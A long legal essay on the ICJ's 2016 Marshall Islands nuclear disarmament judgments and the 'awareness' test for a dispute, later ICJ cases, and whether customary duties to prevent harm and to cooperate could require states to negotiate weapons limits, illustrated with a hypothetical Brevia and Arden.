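The Marshall Islands had not raised any of this privately with the three governments. Senior British personnel had visited the islands before the case, and the ICJ's *Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) on India mentions recent meetings between the two countries on other matters. As evidence of a dispute, the Marshall Islands relied mainly on two public statements:

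- On 26 September 2013, at a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states "to intensify efforts to address their responsibilities" in moving towards disarmament.
- On 13 February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, its delegate declared that "States possessing nuclear arsenals are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". He said Article VI and customary law required negotiations to begin immediately and to reach a conclusion.

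### The awareness test

The United Kingdom argued that under customary law no dispute could exist until the Marshall Islands had given notice of its claim. It relied on Article 43 of the International Law Commission's articles. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because, according to the Commission's commentary, the articles do not deal with the jurisdiction of courts.

The Court also confirmed that a state relying on advance declarations of consent need not negotiate, protest formally or warn the other side before it sues, unless one of the declarations requires this. Judges decide objectively, from the facts, whether a dispute exists. They can consider letters, statements at international conferences and what each state has done. If a state does not answer a claim that calls for a reply, the judges can infer that it disagrees.

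In paragraph 41 the Court then stated the awareness test. A dispute exists when the evidence shows that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the applicant positively opposed its views. The words "could not have been unaware" prevent a government from escaping a case by not reading the applicant's correspondence.

The respondent must in principle have had this awareness by the date of the application. The parties' later conduct or arguments can confirm that a dispute exists, clarify its subject or show that it has disappeared, but they cannot create a dispute.

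### Why the evidence was not enough

The International Court of Justice found that the foreign minister's 2013 statement did not accuse any state of breaching a legal duty. He had not mentioned negotiations, and by asking nuclear-armed states to "intensify" their efforts he had implied that they were already making some. This seems right, because a government that hears such a speech has no reason to think that it faces a legal claim.

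The Nayarit statement was much stronger, since it did allege a breach. The Court gave several reasons for finding it insufficient:

- The United Kingdom had not attended the conference.
- The subject of the conference was the effects of nuclear weapons on people, which is broader than negotiations on disarmament.
- The delegate criticised all nuclear-armed states together and did not specify what the United Kingdom had done wrong.

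The Court concluded that the statement did not call for a British reply, so it could infer nothing from British silence.

The United Kingdom's absence made little difference to the result. India and Pakistan were both at Nayarit, and the Court dismissed the cases against them for almost the same reasons. It relied mainly on the lack of detail in the Marshall Islands' statement there, which it considered especially important because the complaint was about conduct that had not changed for many years. This makes some sense, because a state that has behaved the same way since 1970 and heard general criticism throughout would not learn from one more general criticism that a particular government now intends to hold it responsible.

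The Marshall Islands could have set out the details of its complaint in a one-page letter in 2013, even though the complaint was that the United Kingdom had *not* negotiated. It later told the Court that the United Kingdom had voted against resolutions calling for talks, refused to co-operate with certain diplomatic initiatives and replaced its nuclear weapons.

The two countries' votes at the UN did not establish a legal dispute between them. In December 2013 the General Assembly called for urgent negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention, by 137 votes to 28 with 20 abstentions. The Marshall Islands voted in favour and the United Kingdom against. The Court said that many resolutions contain a large number of propositions, so a vote does not show what a state thinks about each of them. It accepted that voting patterns can be relevant evidence, particularly if a state explains its vote.

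Voting records were also awkward evidence for the Marshall Islands in the other two cases, against Pakistan and India. Pakistan pointed out that it had supported the yearly resolutions following up the 1996 opinion, while the Marshall Islands had abstained several times before 2013. In India's case, the Marshall Islands answered a similar point by saying that it had voted for such resolutions since 2013.

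British conduct, such as modernising the weapons, did not establish a dispute either. The Court accepted that conduct can show what a respondent thinks, but British conduct could not show that the United Kingdom knew what the Marshall Islands thought.

The Marshall Islands also argued that it could notify the United Kingdom of its claim by filing the application, and that the British denials in court proved the disagreement. The Court rejected both arguments because accepting them would leave a respondent no opportunity to react to the claim before the case began.

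### A tied court and an undecided duty

The judges divided almost evenly.

| | United Kingdom | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the NPT | Yes | No | No |
| Law behind the claims | Article VI and custom | Custom | Custom |
| Present at Nayarit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vote that no dispute existed | 8–8, decided by the president's casting vote | 9–7 | 9–7 |
| Vote that the case could not proceed | 9–7 | 10–6 | 10–6 |

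Ronny Abraham, the French president of the Court, cast the deciding vote in the British case. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), he had expressed reservations when the Court developed its recent approach to disputes in a series of judgments that began in 2011, but he considered himself bound by those judgments and voted accordingly.

Six of the eight judges who found that no dispute existed with the United Kingdom came from nuclear-armed states. This is uncomfortable, but it does not prove that nationality decided the votes. In 1996, the judges from all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had supported the Court's conclusion on negotiations.

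Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia accounts for the difference between the two rows of votes. He thought a dispute existed in each case but voted against proceeding because he did not believe the Court could assess one nuclear power's conduct in negotiations without hearing from the others.

The 2016 judgments did not decide whether states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament under customary law, what Article VI requires, or whether any of the three respondents had breached either. In the cases against Pakistan and India, the ICJ said that the existence and extent of customary obligations, and the respondent's compliance with them, were questions for the merits, which it had no jurisdiction to consider. In the British case, it found no need to address the United Kingdom's four other objections and did not reach the merits.

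The Court quoted its 1996 conclusion on negotiations in the historical part of all three judgments without reaffirming or qualifying it. Neither side in the debate about Article VI can therefore claim the judgments as support.

The Court also did not hold that arms control is too political for judges. The United Kingdom had argued that there was no "justiciable" dispute, a term lawyers used in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to distinguish disputes fit for a court from those that were not. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* calls the concept a "legal relic". Yusuf suspects that the United Kingdom revived it because the case concerned nuclear disarmament, and he regrets that the Court did not respond to the argument.

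### Was awareness a new requirement?

The Court presented the awareness test as reflecting its earlier decisions and cited two of them, *Georgia v. Russian Federation* (2011) and *Nicaragua v. Colombia*. It had decided the second on 17 March 2016, the day after the hearings in the British case ended.

The dissenters did not find the test in either judgment. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* (2016) points out that in *Nicaragua v. Colombia* the Court observed that Colombia knew Nicaragua opposed its conduct at sea, but did not say the case would have failed if Colombia had not known. Yusuf reads the 2011 judgment in the same way. Both judges also object to examining what a state knew, and Yusuf doubts that states "possess such cerebral qualities".

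Crawford adds that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever before thrown out a whole case because no dispute existed when the applicant filed it, though they had excluded part of a claim on three occasions. In 2012, for example, the Court declined to rule on Belgium's claim that Senegal had breached customary law by not prosecuting Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad. Belgium's diplomatic notes had mentioned only a treaty against torture, so the Court found that the two states had no dispute about custom. In all three cases the states had discussed a related matter but not the excluded part, which Crawford thinks showed that they had no real disagreement about it.

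Judge Hisashi Owada of Japan, who voted with the majority, replied that awareness was common to the earlier cases even though the Court had not named it as a requirement. In his view, awareness turns a mere difference of positions into a legal dispute.

The dissenters are right about the earlier judgments. The Court had treated the respondent's awareness as a fact in particular cases, and now made it a condition in all of them. But the precedents the dissenters favour do not entirely support them. Crawford relies on a 1925 ruling that a difference of opinion exists "as soon as one of the Governments concerned points out" that the other's attitude conflicts with its own. An applicant can easily meet that test alone, but in doing so it normally makes the other government aware of the disagreement.

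Yusuf finds it contradictory that the Court requires awareness but not notice. He asks how a respondent could become aware except through some sort of notice. In many cases it could not, so the Court's statement that notice is unnecessary helps applicants less than it seems to. But a government can sometimes learn of a claim from a speech it attends, a UN report or its own newspapers, without receiving a letter from the claimant state.

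### A dispute that takes shape in court

Yusuf and Crawford agree with the majority that a state cannot create a dispute simply by suing, but they disagree with the majority about how much of the dispute must exist before it files the case.

Yusuf considers an incipient dispute enough. In his account, one can begin when a state protests against another's conduct. The state that receives the protest can then change its conduct or reject the protest. If it is sued before doing either, and rejects the claim in court, the dispute crystallises during the proceedings. On this view, the Court should treat the periods before and after the application as a continuum.

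He finds the beginnings of such a dispute in the United Kingdom's votes and statements. It had voted every year against the resolutions that followed up the 1996 opinion, and had sometimes explained why. In November 2012 it saw "little value" in taking negotiations forward outside the established forums. In 2011 the prime minister, David Cameron, rejected immediate negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention as the way to a world free of nuclear weapons, but accepted that a convention might eventually provide the legal basis for such a world. In July 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that the government preferred a step-by-step approach and had stayed away from a UN working group on disarmament talks.

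The Marshall Islands said at Nayarit that the law required negotiations to start at once. Yusuf concludes that the two governments already held opposing positions on Article VI. He thinks this distinguishes the case from those against India and Pakistan, where he voted with the majority. He criticises the Court for treating all three cases as almost identical. McNair Chambers, a group of barristers, described the three decisions' grounds as slightly different, but the core reasoning is the same.

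His evidence is better than the Court's brief treatment of it suggests. The Court had just acknowledged that explanations of votes can matter, yet it did not discuss the British ones. These are weak evidence because they mostly concern policy, and a government can think a convention is premature without taking any position on what Article VI requires. The Marshall Islands had stronger evidence in the British government's statements to Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that renewing its nuclear weapons was consistent with the NPT. That is a legal position, and the Nayarit statement contradicts it, at least if the duty to negotiate also restricts modernisation.

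Past cases give Yusuf some support on timing. In 1996 the Court relied on Yugoslavia's denials in court to find that it had a dispute with Bosnia about genocide. In 2005 it found a dispute between Liechtenstein and Germany from what they argued "in the present proceedings", and used their earlier exchanges only as supporting evidence. The 2016 majority answered that the parties in the Bosnian case were at war, so their conduct before the application was enough to establish a dispute, and that Liechtenstein and Germany had clearly been in dispute before their case began. Both answers are plausible on the facts, but less convincing as explanations of the reasons the Court gave at the time.

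### A disagreement among many states

Crawford accepts that the Marshall Islands and the United Kingdom had none of the usual signs of a bilateral dispute, such as letters or meetings. But states argue about disarmament mostly in large conferences, where groups of governments confront each other. He thinks such a disagreement can be multilateral and still count as a series of individual disputes when one member of a group goes to court.

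His main authority is the 1962 judgment in *South West Africa*. A clause required the parties to try negotiation before going to court. Ethiopia and Liberia had opposed South Africa in UN debates, and the Court held that a state that has already taken part in collective negotiations need not go through the "formality and pretence" of separate talks with the same opponent.

On this approach, the Marshall Islands only had to join one side of an existing argument, and it had done so by the time of the Nayarit conference. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa had been condemning the nuclear-weapon states since at least 2013 for not fulfilling their duty to negotiate. Crawford considers it obvious that "States possessing nuclear arsenals" included the United Kingdom, which openly admits having them. He also thinks a conference with "nuclear weapons" in its title was a suitable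 place to raise the matter.

He finds further support in a statement the Marshall Islands made at an NPT conference in 2010, with the United Kingdom present. It said that "a small few" appeared determined to violate the rules that bound them. This is weak evidence, because the statement complained particularly about "testing or assembling nuclear weapons", which in 2010 fitted North Korea far better than the United Kingdom.

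Crawford's general argument is more persuasive. It would be strange if states could negotiate about disarmament as blocs for fifty years without any member of one bloc having a legal disagreement with a member of the other. The majority did not deny that multilateral statements can reveal a dispute, but it required them to show opposition between the two states in the case. *South West Africa* is only a partial argument against that requirement, because the critics there faced one named opponent, while the Marshall Islands was addressing nine governments with different records, four of them outside the NPT.

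One reading in *Marshall Islands Judgments and Multilateral Disputes at the World Court* is that the applicant failed to "bilateralise" its complaint because it did not make specific accusations against each respondent. The practical lesson is that, on the majority's approach, a state can take a worldwide disagreement to the Court only if it first turns its part of that disagreement into a complaint against one government.

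### The respondent's chance to react

The majority's best argument is that it is fairer for a government to learn of a complaint before a case begins, so that it can explain itself, correct its conduct or offer to talk. The argument is particularly strong where the complaint is a failure to negotiate, since the respondent might have answered a letter by agreeing to negotiate.

It is less clear that dismissing the case was the right remedy. By October 2016 the United Kingdom had known about the claim for more than two years and had rejected it in writing and in court. If the Marshall Islands had filed the same papers again the day after the dismissal, the United Kingdom could not have said it was unaware of the claim. Owada himself accepted that a new application might not face the same objection, although it would still have had to overcome the other objections.

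The Court had overlooked such defects before. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2008), it allowed a case to continue although Serbia had not met a condition for appearing before the Court when Croatia sued. It reasoned that if the missing condition has since been met, making the applicant start again does not serve the sound administration of justice. Crawford calls this the *Mavrommatis* principle, after the 1924 case in which the Permanent Court first applied it. He did not need it for his conclusion, because he thought a dispute had existed from the start. Tomka would have extended the principle to the requirement that a dispute exist.

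The 2016 judgment does not mention this line of reasoning. Owada answered that a state cannot sue unless a dispute exists, and that the principle cures only procedural defects. But Serbia's right to appear before the Court was also a serious matter, and the Court had excused that defect. The dissenters' argument is stronger, because the Court could have protected the respondent's chance to react by pausing the case for a few months, without making the Marshall Islands start again.

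Even the United Kingdom accepted that a dispute might form without prior written notice in some cases, depending on their urgency, the severity of the conduct and whether the respondent plainly knew of the opposing view. It gave the example of an urgent request to stop an execution. Crawford agrees and adds that egregious conduct can create a dispute by itself.

### *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

The Court returned to the question six years later, in a case that The Gambia had filed against Myanmar in November 2019. The Gambia sued under the 1948 Genocide Convention over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected, among other things, that the two states had no dispute under the convention when The Gambia filed the case (ICJ, 2022).

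The Court rejected this objection unanimously. According to the law firm Fietta, the Court compared what the two governments had told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 and September 2019 and found that they held opposing views on whether Myanmar was complying with the convention. Myanmar knew of The Gambia's position from the reports of a UN fact-finding mission and from a diplomatic note that The Gambia sent in October 2019, a month before it sued.

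Myanmar had not answered the note. The Court held that a respondent need not expressly oppose a claim and that judges can sometimes infer rejection from silence. Otherwise, a government could avoid a case by refusing to reply. The Court had said in 2016 that silence could count as rejection, but found that the Nayarit statement did not call for an answer. The note to Myanmar clearly called for one because it was addressed to that government and accused it of genocide.

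In this judgment, the Court kept the awareness test but was less suspicious of multilateral evidence. It gave considerable weight to speeches in the General Assembly and to UN reports, which is closer to Crawford's approach than to the tone of the 2016 judgments. Calling this a reversal would be an exaggeration, because The Gambia, unlike the Marshall Islands, had complained about one state's acts against one group of people and had written to that state.

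The ICJ's *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) also suggests how one state can bring a complaint that many share. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation backed The Gambia, and Myanmar argued that the organisation was the real applicant. The judges held that this support did not detract from The Gambia's own status as applicant. A group of states worried about weapons could likewise have one member send the letter and bring the case, provided that member makes a legal claim of its own.

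The Court accepted an even shorter interval between notice and suit in January 2024, when it ordered emergency measures in South Africa's case against Israel under the same convention. South Africa had sent Israel a diplomatic note on 21 December 2023 and sued eight days later. Israel objected that it had not had a reasonable opportunity to respond, but it had already publicly rejected accusations of genocide. The Court found that the two states appeared to have a dispute. It needed only a provisional finding at that stage, so the order is weaker authority than a judgment.

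Both cases concerned allegations of mass killing, and the Court may be more demanding when the complaint is about a slow negotiation. Suppose Brevia believes that Arden is breaching their treaty by refusing to open talks, and its foreign minister is considering three statements:

- "The number of missiles in our region is alarming." This describes a situation, and Arden has no legal claim to answer.
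- "All states with long-range missiles are failing in their legal duty to negotiate." This resembles the Nayarit statement, which the Court found too general.
- "Arden has refused every date we have offered since March and is in breach of Article 4 of our treaty." If Brevia sends this to Arden, and Arden denies it or lets a reasonable time pass without replying, the two states very probably have a dispute.

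The third statement is easy for Brevia to write, but sending it may be risky. Tomka warned that if a state has to give notice before suing, its opponent may withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction before the application arrives. The Marshall Islands did not sue again, and in 2017 the United Kingdom changed its declaration to exclude most claims about nuclear weapons. Brevia therefore has to give Arden enough time to answer the complaint, but as little time as possible to withdraw its consent.

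## Duties to prevent harm and to cooperate before any dispute

Brevia could accuse Arden of a breach because the two had a treaty that obliged them to negotiate. Without one, Brevia would need a duty that arises from the danger itself, and customary law contains two that might apply. Under the duty to prevent, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm beyond its borders. Under the duty to cooperate, states must work together on a shared problem, for example by negotiating. Neither duty depends on a promise or a legal dispute. But courts have developed both mainly in cases about the environment, and how far they extend to weapons is doubtful.

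### From smelter fumes to due diligence

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged crops and forests in the United States. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The International Court of Justice stated a wider rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters: a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania was responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

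The Court applied the rule to the environment in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It said states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas that no state controls, such as the high seas.

Due diligence is the care that a state can reasonably take in the circumstances. It is an obligation of conduct, so harm alone does not prove a breach. If Arden licenses a chemical plant on a shared river, sets proper safety rules and enforces them, it has probably complied even if the plant leaks. It has probably breached the obligation if it never sends an inspector. In 1986 Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the company Sandoz from polluting the Rhine, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous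 Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

### Two pulp mills and a river

Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills in 2005, over strenuous objections from Argentina. The mill stands on the River Uruguay, which forms the border between the two countries, and began operating in November 2007 (Payne 2010). A 1975 treaty required each state to inform the other of such projects, notify it of the details and negotiate.

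In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to co-operate while planning two pulp mills, but not its substantive obligations to protect the river. Uruguay's failure to co-operate was therefore unlawful even though Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. The Court's only remedy was to declare the breach, and the mill already operating stayed open.

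Part of the judgment rests on custom. International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* reports that the Court considered the obligation to inform inherent in the customary principle of prevention. McIntyre's *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* notes that the Court also linked notification of new projects to customary due diligence. The Court held that general international law may now require a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that could cause significant cross-border harm. But Uruguay's duty to negotiate came from the 1975 treaty. The case is therefore good authority for a customary duty to examine and disclose cross-border risks, but weaker authority for a customary duty to negotiate over them.

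The judgment also bears on whether Arden could build missiles during its talks with Brevia. The Court held that Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills during the 1975 treaty's negotiating period, because doing so would have made the negotiations pointless. After that period, the treaty no longer prevented construction. This supports Brevia's argument that conduct outside the talks can defeat them. But it does not establish a general freeze, because the treaty had a procedure for examining each project before work began, and a simple promise to negotiate a cap on missiles does not.

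### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission's articles set out a procedure for any hazardous activity, even without a treaty between the two neighbours. The articles are not themselves a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no convention based on them. They bind states only where they reflect customary law, which they do more clearly on due diligence than on procedural details.

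Suppose Arden wants to build a rocket-fuel plant five kilometres from a Brevian town. Under the articles:

- Arden assesses the risk. If it finds a risk of significant harm in Brevia, it notifies Brevia, sends the assessment and waits up to six months for a reply before authorising the plant.
- If either state asks for consultations, both must look for acceptable preventive measures, based on an equitable balance of interests. They weigh the degree of risk, the plant's importance to Arden, the cost of prevention, other possible sites and Brevia's willingness to share the cost.
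- If they cannot agree, Arden may go ahead, but it must still take Brevia's interests into account.

The International Law Commission calls this exchange "consultation", but it comes close to negotiation because the two states must seek a solution together. Its commentary cites the paragraph of the North Sea judgment on meaningful negotiations, and follows the Lake Lanoux award in not giving the affected state a veto.

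Brevia can also start the process itself. Under Article 11, if it has received no notification but has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, it may ask Arden to reconsider. It must document its reasons, since a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" is not enough. If Arden still sees no risk, it must explain why, and Brevia can then require prompt consultations. During the consultations, Arden must arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk if Brevia asks and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Brevia does not have to allege that Arden has broken the law, so the two states may have no legal dispute.

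"Risk" combines probability with severity, so it includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It is objective, so Arden cannot escape the duty by underestimating a danger that a properly informed observer would have seen. A safe activity can become risky later, as when an earthquake weakens a reservoir. "Harm" covers people and property as well as the environment, which is one reason someone might try to apply the articles to weapons.

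### A harm that every state helps to cause

The fuel plant has one owner and one obvious victim, whereas every state emits greenhouse gases and no single emission causes a particular flood. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested, fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice unanimously held that the customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate both apply to climate change.

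In paragraph 134, the Court held that the duty to prevent extends beyond direct harm from one state to another, rejecting some governments' argument to the contrary. It relied on its statement in the nuclear weapons opinion about areas beyond national control. It added in paragraph 276 that many acts by different states and companies can together create a risk of significant harm, even if nobody can easily identify each state's share. Arden therefore cannot defend its emissions by showing that, on their own, they would make no measurable difference to Brevia's coast.

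The International Court of Justice called the required standard of diligence "stringent" for climate change, because the science is well established and the danger is universal and urgent. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do, and a rich state must generally do more than a poor one. States must also look for the scientific information they need to assess the risk, as far as their capabilities allow.

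#### Acting without certainty

The Court also considered what states must do when the science is uncertain. Under the best-known version of the precautionary approach, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation because full scientific certainty is lacking. The Court used the phrase "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, which avoids a long argument over which term is correct and how much legal force each implies.

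In the opinion, precaution guides the interpretation of other rules, including how much care the duty to prevent demands, but the Court did not treat it as a separate source of obligations. In paragraph 294, the judges agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government therefore cannot wait for proof of disaster before taking any precautions. But some evidence of risk is still required, and precaution does not determine which measure a state must choose. A state might respond with research, safety rules or talks.

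#### Obligations owed to every state

The Court held that the obligations to protect the climate are *erga omnes*, meaning each state owes them to all others. It reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. If Arden breaches these obligations, even a state that has suffered no damage may demand that Arden stop and promise not to do it again. That state cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can demand that Arden compensate those injured. Any state bringing a claim would still need a basis for the Court's jurisdiction and a legal dispute with Arden.

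### What the duty to cooperate demands

The Court derived the customary duty to cooperate from the UN Charter, the General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, environmental treaties and declarations, and related state practice. It linked this duty closely to prevention, because states that act without coordination may achieve little. For example, the climate does not benefit if Arden closes its coal plants while Brevia opens the same number.

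In paragraph 304, the Court said that cooperation must be sustained and continuous, and called treaties and their coordinated implementation "a principal expression" of it. The Court added that states "are not required to conclude treaties", but must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action.

| Must a state... | What the Court said in 2025 |
|---|---|
| cooperate on climate change? | Yes. It is a legal obligation and "not a matter of choice" (paragraph 308). |
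| make good-faith efforts towards collective action? | Yes (paragraph 304). |
| conclude a treaty? | No (paragraph 304). |
| join the existing climate treaties? | The Court stated no such duty, but a state that stays out and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that it meets its customary obligations (paragraph 315). |
| help to create further treaty obligations? | Possibly, if existing cooperation no longer serves its purpose (paragraph 307). |

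The Court's eight paragraphs on what this duty requires come close to a duty to negotiate, though they never use the word "negotiate". States "must co-operate to achieve concrete emission reduction targets", or at least a method for working out each state's contribution, and it is hard to see how they could do that without talks. A government that refused every meeting and proposed no other form of joint action could hardly claim to be making a good-faith effort.

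In one sentence of paragraph 304, the Court seems to go further, saying that on climate change the duty "requires agreement" on forms of genuine cooperation, such as those in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Taken literally, this would be an obligation of result, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that states need not conclude treaties, though they could perhaps agree on something less formal, such as a shared plan. The better reading is probably that states must seriously try to agree, because the Court classified the similar duty in the UN climate convention as an obligation of conduct, and no state can reach an agreement alone.

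The opinion therefore requires less than the 1996 finding on nuclear disarmament, which refers to bringing negotiations to a conclusion, but the duty it describes rests on custom and binds all states. It is consistent with the judgment against Bolivia because Bolivia had relied on what Chile had said and done, whereas the climate duty comes from a danger that no state can avert alone. The Court still left states some of the same freedom. They may choose how to cooperate, provided they act in good faith and with due diligence (paragraph 262), but they may not use this discretion as an excuse for not cooperating or present their efforts as entirely voluntary (paragraph 306).

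### Do these duties reach weapons?

Burroughs connects the climate opinion to the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court said that their destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time" and could destroy all civilization and the planet's entire ecosystem. If the duty to prevent harm applies to a global danger that builds up from many states' emissions, it seems odd for it not to apply to one that could do comparable damage within hours.

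Burroughs suggests that when the Court addressed disarmament in 1996, it in effect applied a principle of prevention "writ large", which covered harm to civilians, infrastructure and civilization as well as nature. He also sees cooperation behind the Court's emphasis on good faith. Both opinions quote the same passage on trust and confidence in international cooperation from the 1974 judgments on French nuclear tests.

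This reading is attractive, but Burroughs acknowledges its limits. The Court did not expressly refer to a duty to cooperate in 1996, and it placed the prevention of environmental harm within the law governing the conduct of war. It drew its conclusion on disarmament from the NPT and UN resolutions, not from a duty to prevent harm.

#### Accidents and attacks

The most direct obstacle is in the International Law Commission's commentary to its 2001 articles. The articles cover harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission explains that use in war is not such a consequence of stockpiling weapons, but that stockpiling may carry an "inherent risk of disastrous misadventure" because the stored materials can explode or burn.

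If Arden keeps 200 missiles in a depot near the border, Brevia can therefore ask for consultations about fire safety or about moving the missiles elsewhere. It cannot use the articles to demand talks on the ground that Arden might fire the missiles at Brevia. An attack would follow from a later decision by Arden's government, and separate rules on the use of force govern that decision.

The limit to physical consequences is arguably partly a matter of convenience. The Commission adopted it to keep its project "within a manageable scope" and to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, so custom might extend further. But a lawyer who relies on a broader duty needs positive evidence that states accept it for weapons, and the example of the stockpile suggests that they do not.

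An accidental nuclear launch is a harder case. Nobody would have decided to go to war, and a low probability of disastrous harm fits the Commission's definition of risk. The commentary bases its example on the explosive properties of stored materials and does not mention faulty warning systems or mistaken orders. A court could still treat these as part of the same danger, especially if missiles stand ready to fire within minutes. Brevia would then have a fairly good argument for talks on alert levels and safeguards. It might even argue for a limit on missile numbers if it could show that having more missiles on alert makes an accident more likely.

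#### A duty built for the environment

The climate opinion concerns a duty to cooperate "for the protection of the environment", and much of the evidence for that duty consists of environmental treaties and declarations. A court would need comparable evidence to find a similar duty for weapons. The 1970 Declaration offers some, because it also provides that all states "shall pursue in good faith negotiations" for a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The Court has treated the Declaration as an indication of what states believe the law requires, both on the use of force in Nicaragua's case and on cooperation in the 2025 climate opinion. But in the climate opinion it also relied on related state practice. The practice of rival military powers gives much less support for a duty to negotiate, and a 1970 provision on general disarmament does not show that they must negotiate limits on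 each particular arms race.

Two cases from outside environmental law weaken the objection that the duty to prevent harm originated in that field. *Corfu Channel*, one of the precedents for the duty, was about naval mines. In its climate opinion, the Court explains due diligence by quoting its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, so that standard clearly applies outside environmental law. But neither case supports a duty to negotiate arms limits. The mines lay in a strait where foreign ships had a right of passage, and in the Bosnian case a treaty expressly required states to prevent genocide.

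In its nuclear weapons opinion, the Court did not believe that environmental treaties were meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence, but it said that a state must consider the environment when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. These remarks concern the use of weapons and do not clearly exempt all peacetime military activity from environmental duties. A nuclear test that spreads fallout over a neighbouring state causes physical harm whatever its military purpose. Using a general duty of care to limit the size of an arsenal, however, would circumvent the rule in the Nicaragua case that a state's level of armaments can be limited only by rules it has accepted.

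#### Evidence and choice of means

A missile race between Arden and Brevia resembles climate change in that both states contribute to a danger neither can remove alone. But emissions warm the planet whatever governments intend, and states broadly accept the reports of an international scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The danger from missiles depends largely on political choices, and governments disagree about whether more weapons make war more likely or deter it. Precaution does not settle this disagreement, because Brevia can call Arden's build-up a plausible threat of serious harm, and Arden can say the same about cutting its arsenal while Brevia keeps its own.

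Even if the duty to cooperate extended to the whole arms race, Brevia might not get talks on a missile cap. In the climate opinion, the collective temperature goal gives a rough measure of whether joint efforts are enough. Arden and Brevia have no agreed goal for missiles, so Arden could instead propose a hotline, advance notice of test launches and inspections of its storage sites. If it carried these out seriously, a court would find it hard to say that Arden had refused to cooperate. Brevia would have to show that those measures left a serious risk that only a limit on missiles could reduce.

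## Promises to negotiate on other new weapons

If customary law obliged states to negotiate limits on every dangerous new weapon, how they have dealt with such weapons should provide evidence of it. Article VI of the NPT is one of several treaty promises to negotiate on a particular kind of weapon. States have also banned a weapon without first promising to negotiate on it, and have discussed others for decades without result.

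### Two treaty promises from the early 1970s

In the 1960s governments usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 the United Kingdom proposed banning biological weapons first, since armies relied on them less. Many other states feared that a separate treaty would remove the pressure for a chemical ban. Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was meant to reassure them. In it, the parties affirm the "recognized objective of effective prohibition of chemical weapons" and undertake to continue negotiations in good faith "with a view to reaching early agreement".

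Article IX is more specific than Article VI because it commits parties to negotiating a ban on developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, and the destruction of existing ones. A party willing to discuss only smaller stockpiles would not be negotiating on what it had promised. Even so, the words "with a view to" point to an obligation of conduct.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1987, while the talks continued in Geneva, the United States began producing a new type of chemical shell. No court ruled on whether this production was compatible with Article IX. The article's contribution to the final treaty is hard to judge, because the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s probably mattered more. But the article made it difficult for any party to claim that there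 was nothing left to negotiate.

The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of 12 nautical miles. In Article V, the parties undertake to continue negotiations in good faith on further measures "for the prevention of an arms race" there. This promise matters to the question of timing because it obliges states to negotiate about a race that has not started.

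More than fifty years later, the parties have not concluded a further treaty under Article V, but this is weak evidence of a breach. The article does not say what the "further measures" should achieve, and navies had little reason to fix weapons to the seabed when submarines could carry them. A state that wanted to enforce the promise would first have to propose a measure and be refused.

### Blinding lasers and outer space

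The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. In October 1995 its parties agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Several armies had worked on such weapons, but none had deployed them widely. The protocol bans their use and transfer, but not their development.

The parties to the CCW had not promised to negotiate the ban on blinding lasers. Under the convention, any party may propose a new protocol, but none has to negotiate one. States also gave up fairly little by agreeing to the ban. Few commanders depended on blinding lasers, and the protocol does not cover blindness that other military lasers, such as range-finders, cause incidentally. The ban shows that states can choose to limit a weapon early, but it is weak evidence that they believed they were legally required to do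 so.

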